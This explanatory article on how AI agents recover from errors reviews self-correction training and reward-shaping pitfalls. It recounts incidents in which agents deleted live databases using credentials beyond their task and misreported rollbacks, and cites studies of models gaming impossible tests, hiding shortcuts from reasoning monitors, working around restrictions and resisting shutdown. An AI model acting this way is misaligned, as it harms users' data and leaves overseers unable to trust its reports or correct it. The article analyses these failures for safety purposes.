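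A language agent can get the same kind of practice on copies of files and databases. ReTRAIL, the method in *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), trains a single model to act and to reflect on its actions, and rewinds the environment during reinforcement learning.

### Training language models to correct themselves

Models are unreliable at reviewing their own work unaided if they haven't been trained to do it, so researchers have tried to train them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems and then review each answer without being told whether it was right (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Before training, the model got 52.6% right at first but 41.4% after the review, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

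Training the model on wrong answers paired with right ones helped very little, producing a gain of 1.8 percentage points between attempts. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, the review no longer changed the outcome on any problem. Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The examples contained mistakes from an earlier version of the model, and the model got better at fixing those while getting worse at fixing its own, which is the problem Ross and colleagues described. The model could also do well in training by giving its best answer first and leaving it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same behavior.

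SCoRe uses two stages of reinforcement learning to train a model to review and correct its own answers. The first stage trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so that the model has real mistakes to correct. The second stage trains both answers, adding a bonus when the model changes a wrong answer to a right one and an equally large penalty when it does the reverse. The trained model got 60.0% of its first answers right and 64.4% of its second answers right.

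The change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Most of this improvement came from a 14.4-point fall in the share of problems on which the review spoiled a right answer. The share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points. However, the model fixed a larger proportion of its remaining mistakes, about 14.5% compared with 10% before.

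More recent methods train on whole agent runs. ReflectPO, which Li and Cai published in October 2026, creates its own recovery practice:

1. The agent attempts a task several times. The software looks for points where similar runs diverged and ended differently, and for runs that went in circles.
2. A stronger model examines the steps in question and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
3. The software restores a snapshot from after those steps, and the agent continues from there with the hint.
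4. The training signal is the new run's final reward minus the original run's. Only actions after the restart receive it.
5. The software removes the hint before updating the model, so that the agent learns to recover without one.

On two tool-use benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's combined score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's rose from 33.2 to 36.6. Of the larger model's gain, about 1.7 points came from ordinary reinforcement learning, 1.9 from a finer method of crediting individual actions, and 2.1 from the recovery runs.

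Recovery itself improved less than these scores might suggest. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected every error in only 14% of runs that contained errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed this, and ReflectPO did 2.7 points better. The agent trained with ReflectPO therefore probably still leaves at least one error uncorrected in about five out of six such runs, and some of its higher score comes from making fewer errors.

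*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a larger effect from ordinary reinforcement learning than Li and Cai found. Both a trained model and its untrained version took one action at each of 191 points where a tool call had just failed. The trained model corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the untrained one 27.2%. The two studies' results probably differ because a failed call usually produces an error message, while Li and Cai counted every error that a judging model could find. Ordinary training may teach agents to respond to errors that produce a message without helping much with those that don't.

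Agents also need to learn when to leave their work alone, since false alarms can make repairs do more harm than good. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested how models respond when another model disputes their answer. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, and 84% of the time when the challenger was right. The figures for Gemma-2 9B were 25% and 93%, which suggests that it gave in to most objections, whether right or wrong.

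Abbasloo and Cheng trained each model to argue against its own answer, judge the argument and then answer again. The reward penalizes abandoning a right answer as heavily as rejecting a valid objection. Averaged over eleven leading challengers, the models trained this way gave up fewer right answers than models with ordinary training, by 25 points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. Training for accuracy alone had improved first answers but had not made the models better at defending them.

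### Bonuses that pay for breaking things

In their survey of research, Chen and colleagues found that a single reward at the end of a task becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If an invoice agent fails at step 340 because of an error at step 12, the final reward doesn't show where the error occurred. Developers therefore also reward useful behavior along the way, and repairing an error seems an obvious behavior to reward.

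Suppose the invoice agent earns 100 points for finishing correctly and one more for each draft it repairs. It earns 100 points if it gets all 400 drafts right the first time, but 500 if it puts a wrong total in every draft and then corrects them all. Even if the agent doesn't plan this, attempts in which it happens to make and fix more errors score higher, so training makes the behavior more common.

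SCoRe's bonus for correcting an answer could have encouraged the model to get its first answer wrong. At the second attempt, the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer plus 10 times the change in correctness. If training credited the first answer with the rewards from both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one would receive 11, while two right answers would receive 2. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so a later correction did not increase the reward for a wrong first answer.

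Another experiment gave the first answer 80% credit for what followed and used a multiplier of 1 instead of 10. The model went back to not revising its answers. At those values, two right answers earn 1.8 and a repair earns 1.6, so the model had no reason to get its first answer wrong on purpose, and the experiment does not show whether it would have learned to.

A general solution dates from 1999, when Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping. The developer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. An action that leads from s to s′ earns the bonus

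γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 1 first. If the agent goes from a good state A to a broken state B and back, its bonuses are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(B)] = 0

For the invoices, the potential could be the negative of the number of wrong drafts. The agent loses one point for spoiling a draft and regains it for repairing the draft, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle. It still gets immediate credit for repairing an error that was already there.

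The result also holds when γ is below 1. Summing the discounted bonuses over a run of n steps cancels the intermediate potentials and leaves γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the developer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does. The bonuses can therefore speed up learning without changing which behavior earns the most reward.

SCoRe's bonus is half of such a scheme because it rewards the change from the first answer to the second, but not the change from no answer to a right one. The table includes both halves, with a potential of 10 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one. It shows the total undiscounted reward across both attempts.

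| First answer | Second answer | No bonus | Bonus on the second answer only | Bonus on both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the bonus applies to both answers, being right twice again earns the highest reward. But the first answer then matters as much as the correction, so the agent may go back to never revising.

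Giving bonuses only when the final answer is right is a less complete fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes an agent that collected separate rewards for good behavior. By step 1,302 of training, its reward was still rising but its accuracy was falling. Making those rewards conditional on a right answer removes the incentive to collect them without solving the task. But the invoice agent that spoils and repairs 400 drafts finishes correctly, so it would still get its 500 points.

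Dropping the bonuses removes the incentive to break things, but rewarding only the final answer does not discourage breaking them. Abbasloo and Cheng found that models trained only for accuracy increasingly abandoned right answers and then returned to them. This does little harm when the answer is a number, but an agent that briefly deletes a customer's account may do damage that the final state does not show. ReflectPO assigns credit more carefully, giving the actions that caused an error no share of the reward for a later recovery.

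### Penalties that teach concealment

Potential-based shaping relies on the developer being able to measure the true state. If the potential counts only the wrong drafts that a checker detects, the agent earns as much reward for hiding a wrong draft from the checker as for correcting it. The same problem arises when a penalty depends on what the agent writes about its own work.

Google ran into this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing a program that only outputs the answers a test expects. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of shortcut-related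 terms in its reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had caused it to stop mentioning them. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It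 warns that later models could inherit the habit of leaving things out of their reasoning if developers train them on the reasoning of affected models.

This matters for recovery because an agent's admission is often the quickest way for anyone to learn about an error. Suppose that during training an admitted error costs the agent a points, and an error it hides costs P points if a check finds it, which happens with probability d. The agent does better by admitting the error only if

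a < d × P

If the penalty P for a discovered error is 10 points and checks find 30% of hidden errors, the agent loses an average of 3 points for each error it hides. Deducting 10 points for an admitted error would train the agent to hide its errors. Rewarding it for admitting errors would recreate the break-and-mend problem, since it could make errors in order to confess them. The penalty for an admitted error should be more than 0 but less than 3 points, so that making no error is best and admitting one is better than hiding it.

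That range shrinks if the agent gets better at hiding errors. With a penalty of 2 for admitted errors, the agent does better by admitting them when checks find 30% of hidden ones. If checks find only 5%, hiding an error loses 0.5 points on average, so the agent does better by hiding it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes a similar argument about safety rules. When an imperfect monitor decides the penalties, breaking a rule can earn more reward than following it, and further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. Better monitoring helps, but Baum argues that it leaves developers in a contest where even one loss may be too many.

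Developers can avoid part of the problem by penalizing errors based on the work itself, not on the agent's reasoning or admissions. If a test finds a doubled tax, the agent gets the same penalty whether or not it mentioned the mistake, so it gains nothing by staying silent. But for errors that no test would find, any penalty triggered by the agent's own report trains it not to report them. Baum argues that even if developers don't penalize the reasoning, rewards for results can still favor reasoning in which the agent convinces itself to commit a violation.

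## What agents have done when things went wrong

In benchmarks and training, agents usually work on disposable copies. Since 2025, developers have published accounts of agents destroying live data. Most come from the person who lost the data, and several quote the agent's explanation. Models write these explanations afterward, from whatever record is in their context, so they are weak evidence of why the agent acted.

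### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. Around 18 July, it ran a command anyway and wiped the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

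The agent's first error seems to have been a misreading. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent wrote that it had seen an empty database and assumed the command would be safe. It also wrote that it had "panicked", which explains little about how the model chose the command.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to breaking the freeze, but then wrongly told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback did not work on databases. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he said the rollback did work. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, also listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback covers.

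That second error could have done more harm than the first. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data or started to rebuild it by hand. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing how often these tools are wrong, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

The damage was possible because the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database. Lemkin found no way to enforce the freeze and reported that the agent broke it again on 20 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin got the data back, and neither report mentions lasting loss.

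### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident with a coding agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that a credential did not match.

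The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single deletion request to the hosting company. The volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked.

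Crane's post and Railway's statement show that Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model inside it (Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway hosted the database. The agent used a Railway token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. Some press accounts get these details wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* calls Cursor Railway's code editor. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used an AWS key.

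Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but a request sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests.

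Railway still had backups, although Crane had good reason to think they were gone. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the latest one Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while rental companies faced Saturday customers whose reservations they could not see. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all of it back, and explains that Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster.

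### A live database mistaken for a disposable one, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it fix problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a program that manages the structure of databases. One of Prisma's functions makes a comparison using a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave this function the address of the live database, which destroyed the database (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

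Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began rebuilding them from an outdated set of instructions. Two tables disappeared altogether because the instructions predated them.

A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. Unlike the agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases, it reported this without being asked.

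The agent's account could write to the live database and no step required approval, so nothing limited the damage while it was happening. Backups and copies elsewhere saved part of the content. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of it.

### 48,000 deleted files, September 2026

In the next case, a developer was using Claude Code to repair software for analyzing stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project where the agent could test changes without touching the originals.

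An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, it deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror and 48,218 (87%) were the developer's working files.

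Afterwards the agent told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something. The script had already finished. It had also damaged the project's Git history, which the developer might otherwise have used to recover the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

Neither report describes a successful recovery. The evidence is also weaker than for PocketOS, where the hosting company confirmed the deletion. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

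### When the repair did the damage

In some of these cases, an agent caused the damage while trying to get past a smaller problem. In others, nothing had gone wrong until the agent took the harmful action.

| Case | What came first | What destroyed the data | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A database that looked empty | A command the agent assumed was safe | The data, apparently in full |
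| PocketOS | A credential mismatch in staging | Deleting a volume to fix the mismatch | All of it, according to Railway |
| Live website database | No reported obstacle | A comparison that used the live database as a disposable one | Most of it |
| 48,000 files | A script that could not update a copy | The agent's replacement script | No reported recovery |

PocketOS is the clearest case of a harmful repair. The mismatch affected only a test system, so the agent could have stopped and asked. The September agent was also working around an obstacle, although deleting the old mirror was part of its job. In the July case, the first harmful step was part of the assigned work. Replit is harder to classify because the only evidence that the agent was reacting to a problem is its own explanation.

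An agent can also do more damage by trying to undo its own mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent, trying to undo an earlier error, mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. The agent had correctly noticed the error but would have done less harm by leaving it alone.

A safety test can itself cause damage. In August 2026, a developer named Guillemot asked Claude Fable 5 for a script that would clear up temporary files without deleting anything important. 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026) reports that while the model was reviewing its own code, Anthropic's safeguards switched the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory, and the script passed. But when Opus 4.8 cleaned up after the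 test, it used a variable that still contained the home directory's location, and it began deleting that directory. Guillemot stopped the process as soon as the problem became visible, but by then it had erased 700 gigabytes, including a week's work.

An agent's failure can also start with a person's mistake. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Claude Code then erased a live website and its database instead of some duplicates.

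Most of these agents mistook live data for test data, an original for a copy, or a home directory for temporary files. The deletion commands worked as designed and gave no error, so retry rules would not have helped. A harness could instead check what a deletion would affect just before running it. In the mirror case, it could have listed the affected files and found that most were outside the folder the agent meant to delete.

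Honest reporting came too late to prevent these losses. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The July and September agents did stop and report, which probably prevented further damage. But a person can do little to step in within nine seconds, or even 103, so how much the developers recovered depended mainly on the protected backups and permissions already in place.

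### What the incidents cannot show

These incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks in which an agent could have deleted live data and did not. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million tasks, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

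The cases are self-selected. A developer is more likely to post about a lost database than about an agent that stopped in time, and reporters are more likely to cover the post if the agent's apology was amusing. 6abc reports that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Successful recoveries rarely get attention, so these incidents cannot be used to estimate what share of errors agents repair.

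Silent errors are also missing from the published cases, because developers cannot report what they never noticed. Deletions therefore probably make up a larger share of those cases than of the actual damage.

The incidents also can't be used to rank models. Several involve Claude, but that could be because many programmers use Claude Code, or because its users give it more access. Four cases with different products, instructions and permissions can't establish that agents improved between the Replit agent's false claim about rollback in 2025 and the unprompted admissions of 2026.

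Some users who report failures may also blame the wrong program. One developer who had accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved changes later traced the fault to another tool they had built and left running on the same machine.

### Tests that an honest agent must fail

Controlled tests can measure how often agents misbehave, because researchers decide how many times an agent faces the same temptation. In October 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published ImpossibleBench, which measures what coding agents do when they cannot succeed honestly. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written description. An agent can pass these tests only by violating the description, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

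OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version of a benchmark based on SWE-bench, which it could do only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often, perhaps in part because they were better at finding a way to pass. When an agent tries to recover from an error and treats each failed test as an obstacle, it may keep working until the tests no longer show whether its code is correct.

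Agents cheated much less when they had an acceptable way to stop. In another version, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, but only 9% when it could flag the task for a person. For OpenAI's older o3 model, the rate fell from 49% to 12%. Stricter instructions also helped, though their effect varied with the task. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks, where test results help them find mistakes.

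The researchers also used language models to detect the cheating. These models caught almost nine in ten cases in short programs, but only about half in larger projects, where agents often gave plausible reasons for what they had done.

ImpossibleBench reports cheating as a share of tasks attempted, but its rates don't carry over to everyday work. Every task in it is impossible, while most real tasks have an honest solution. If 2% of a company's tasks had contradictory tests and its agent cheated on 76% of those, this kind of cheating would affect about 1.5% of all its tasks. The models tested are also more than a year old.

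### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the problems they found before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported that the model was sometimes too eager to finish a task and took risky actions without asking. In some cases it found and used credentials that nobody had given it for the purpose. Two months later, an agent running the same model used credentials this way at PocketOS. Anthropic had therefore seen similar behavior before release, although the card doesn't prove that the same tendency caused the incident.

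The card also said that when a tool failed or returned something unexpected, the model sometimes misrepresented the result. This hides the error from the user.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions of the model took actions that they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. At that rate, ten million interactions could still include up to 100 such cases. The figure covers only the concealment that Anthropic detected, and the Gemini 4 Argon penalty showed that a model can stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

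Some comparisons favor newer models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported signs of deception, such as claims of work the model had not done, in 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% of o3's. But ImpossibleBench found that GPT-5 still often violated specifications to pass tests. These figures do not cover models released since the summer of 2026.

A falling failure rate also doesn't guarantee less harm, because each failure may do more damage. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure it had, but judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. More capable models get harder tasks and wider access, and they can find ways around obstacles that weaker models would miss.

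## Which recovery behaviors are safe to want

Resilience engineers value people who improvise when procedures run out. Woods gives the example of emergency departments, which adapt to a mass casualty event by drawing on new resources, relationships and priorities. This is called graceful extensibility, and a hospital without it might collapse under the load. By contrast, people who oversee AI agents often give an agent a budget and a set of permissions and expect it to stay within them, even if that leaves the task unfinished.

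An agent that searches other folders for a missing price list is being resourceful, and so was the PocketOS agent when it looked for a credential that would let it delete a storage volume. Developers who train agents to overcome obstacles therefore have to decide which obstacles the agents should leave alone.

### The case for resourceful agents

*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from the research group GitHub Next, argues that agents are useful because they find another way to reach a goal when the first one fails. Ordinary software handles trouble with strategies that programmers chose in advance, such as timeouts and retries. In the essay's example, someone asks an agent for the exact date of their college graduation. The agent can't access the college's records, but it can search for old emails, an invitation to the celebration dinner or photos of the graduation gown.

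The essay names three strategies that agents already use. Each has a harmful counterpart, as the invented examples in the table show.

| Strategy | Helpful use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Modified resubmission: change a rejected request and send it again | A supplier's website wants dates in a new format, so the agent reformats its order | Payments over $5,000 need approval, so the agent splits one into smaller payments |
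| Resource rediscovery: look elsewhere for something missing | The price list has moved to another folder, and the agent finds it | The agent's credential lacks permission, so it finds someone else's |
| Error reclassification: accept an error response that contains what the agent needs | A stock query returns a warning along with the right figure | A privacy filter rejects a file but displays part of it, and the agent uses that part |

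GitHub Next adds that agents should do all this "within the boundaries and guardrails that we've set for them". The argument depends on that condition because the middle and right-hand columns contain the same skills.

Resilience engineers such as Provan and colleagues would add that nobody can write boundaries that fit every situation. An agent that stopped at every surprise would hand most of the difficult work back to its users, who gave it the task so that they wouldn't have to do that work themselves.

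### The case for bounded agents

The evidence for improvisation comes from trained people who are accountable for their actions and whose colleagues can learn from what they improvise. Woods describes how teams that run large digital services review each incident without assigning blame and change how they manage the system. A workaround that an agent finds at step 200 may never be reviewed, because nobody knows about it.

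Unlike people, agents can also be copies of one another. If a model learns to get around an approval rule, every copy of it may do the same, in thousands of companies at once, whereas a clerk who does so causes a problem in only one office.

Recent evidence suggests that leading models still work around restrictions. Neely (2026), in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task*, summarizes a report that Anthropic published on 9 October 2026. In some evaluations, when a restriction kept Claude from completing its task, Claude worked around it when it should have stopped. Once, it submitted a form on a live website, which it was not supposed to do. Anthropic reported that the impact was minimal.

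One objection is that limits only help if someone competent is watching. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, because developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no way to do so, and long use of automation weakens the skills that reviewers need. This is a good argument against relying on people to approve each action, but it does not justify letting agents exceed their limits, since a distracted reviewer is also less likely to notice when they do. It is a reason to use limits that the harness can enforce without anyone's attention, and to give reviewers the better tools that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

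Another objection is that stopping can do harm. Neely accepts that a hard stop at the wrong moment is itself a failure, but takes this as a reason to plan the recovery in advance while keeping the limit. The database migration described earlier supports this view, since a better plan made it safe for the agent to stop during the copying.

### What the agent treats as a fault

Both sides could agree that an agent should work around a broken website but not a ban. So how resourceful an agent should be matters less than which obstacles it treats as faults to work around.

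In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, a permission system that refuses an unauthorized request is delivering correct service, so the agent has nothing to recover from. The same is true of a spending limit, an approval that will not come until morning, and an order to shut down. An agent that handles these the way it handles a timeout will try to work around oversight, and it will succeed more often as it gets better at recovery.

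An agent can also treat a person as a fault to recover from. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. Their only task was to deliver a package. In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then went on with the delivery. A simulation that includes a gun may prompt models to use it, so this rate is weak evidence about real robots. But Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone in any scene, which suggests that this way of dealing with obstacles is avoidable.

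A deliberate refusal and a malfunction can look the same. An agent that sees "access denied" may not know whether someone revoked its access or a password expired by accident. Assuming it was an accident is risky, even if most refusals are accidental. Suppose 95% are accidental, asking a person costs $20, and working around a deliberate refusal costs $4,000 on average. Working around every refusal would cost an average of $200 per refusal (0.05 × $4,000), ten times as much as asking. An agent that can't tell the difference should therefore assume the refusal is deliberate.

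Developers can reduce the need for such guesses. GitHub Next recommends that systems explain why they rejected a request so that agents can correct it. Developers could also include in each refusal whether a rule or a malfunction caused it and whom to ask for an exception. Including a contact matters because agents in ImpossibleBench cheated much less when they could flag a task for a person.

### Safe interruptibility

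Training can teach an agent to avoid being stopped even if nobody intends it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But half the time it rains on the robot when it goes outside, and a person shuts it down and takes it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying then averages about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

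Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, no matter how often it has been interrupted, it eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

Their method has two parts. When someone presses the button, the software temporarily replaces the robot's choices with a fixed behavior, such as standing still. The robot must then learn without counting those forced actions as its own. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target:

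Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. Suppose going outside earns nothing in itself, the best action there is worth 10, the forced shutdown is worth 0, and γ is 1. If a person interrupts half the time, Q-learning values going outside at 10, because it ignores what the robot was forced to do. Sarsa values it at 5. If staying indoors is worth 6, only the Q-learning robot goes outside. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Its update uses an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

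The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other and will try every action infinitely often. An agent that has permanently deleted a database can't return to the situation before the deletion, so the proofs don't cover it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly, can be made safely interruptible. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses such methods.

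The method also does not cover an agent that works out the consequences of a shutdown without ever having experienced an interruption. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent pursuing a goal will by default resist being switched off if it understands that it would then achieve less of that goal. In tests since 2025, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow it.

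An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare for an interruption. If the harness stops the agent at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should not begin replacing a live table at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. An agent that handles databases therefore has to plan for interruptions without trying to make them less likely.

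### Undoing the task and blocking other people

Rewarding an agent for putting things back can also go wrong. Researchers found this while trying to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties of the form

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

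The baseline is the state that the agent's effects are measured against, d measures how far the current state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Three baselines were tested in small simulated worlds.

| Baseline | The penalty compares the world with | Problem in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How it was when the agent began | The agent may block changes made by others |
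| Inaction | How it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own task |
| Stepwise inaction | How it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | Neither of these |

The first problem appeared in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer to eat and the agent only has to walk past. When the baseline is the starting state, an eaten dish counts as a change that the agent can't reverse. Under two of the three measures of d, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

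The second problem is called offsetting. The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under an inaction baseline a saved vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Suppose the reward is 50, the penalty is 1 per step and the run lasts 20 steps. An agent that saves the vase at step 2 and leaves it alone is penalized for 18 steps and ends with 32. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 6, it is penalized for only four steps and ends with 46. In the experiments, several penalties led the agent to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

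The invoice agent could have similar incentives. Suppose the wholesaler asks it to correct 30 wrong prices and scores it on leaving the database as it found it. The agent could raise its score by correcting the prices, reporting success and then restoring the old ones, or by removing a product that an employee added in the meantime. The experiments show that "put everything back as it was" is a bad goal, and a user could easily give an agent that goal in ordinary words. Current agents may not behave this way, because language models rarely receive a mathematical penalty like the one in these experiments.

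Some offsetting is useful, however. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door behind it, or the wind may knock over a vase. They conclude that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, and keep the results that were the point of the task, such as a rescued vase. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent should delete its temporary files and keep the corrected prices. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either kind of change.

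Researchers have proposed rewarding the agent for every step on which its task stays finished, so that it has a reason not to undo its work. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this also gives the agent a reason to prevent a shutdown. If a finished task earns one point per step for 100 steps, an agent switched off at step 40 loses the remaining 60 points. Krakovna and colleagues also found that some penalties for side effects led the agent to disable its off switch. These penalties applied when the agent lost options but not when it gained them, and disabling the off switch probably counted as a gain.

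The baseline matters for recovery because it determines which changes the agent is responsible for. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes the baseline's purpose as filtering out outcomes the agent did not cause, even bad ones. By that standard, an agent should repair its own damage and leave other people's changes alone unless someone asks it to deal with them.

### Six tests for a recovery

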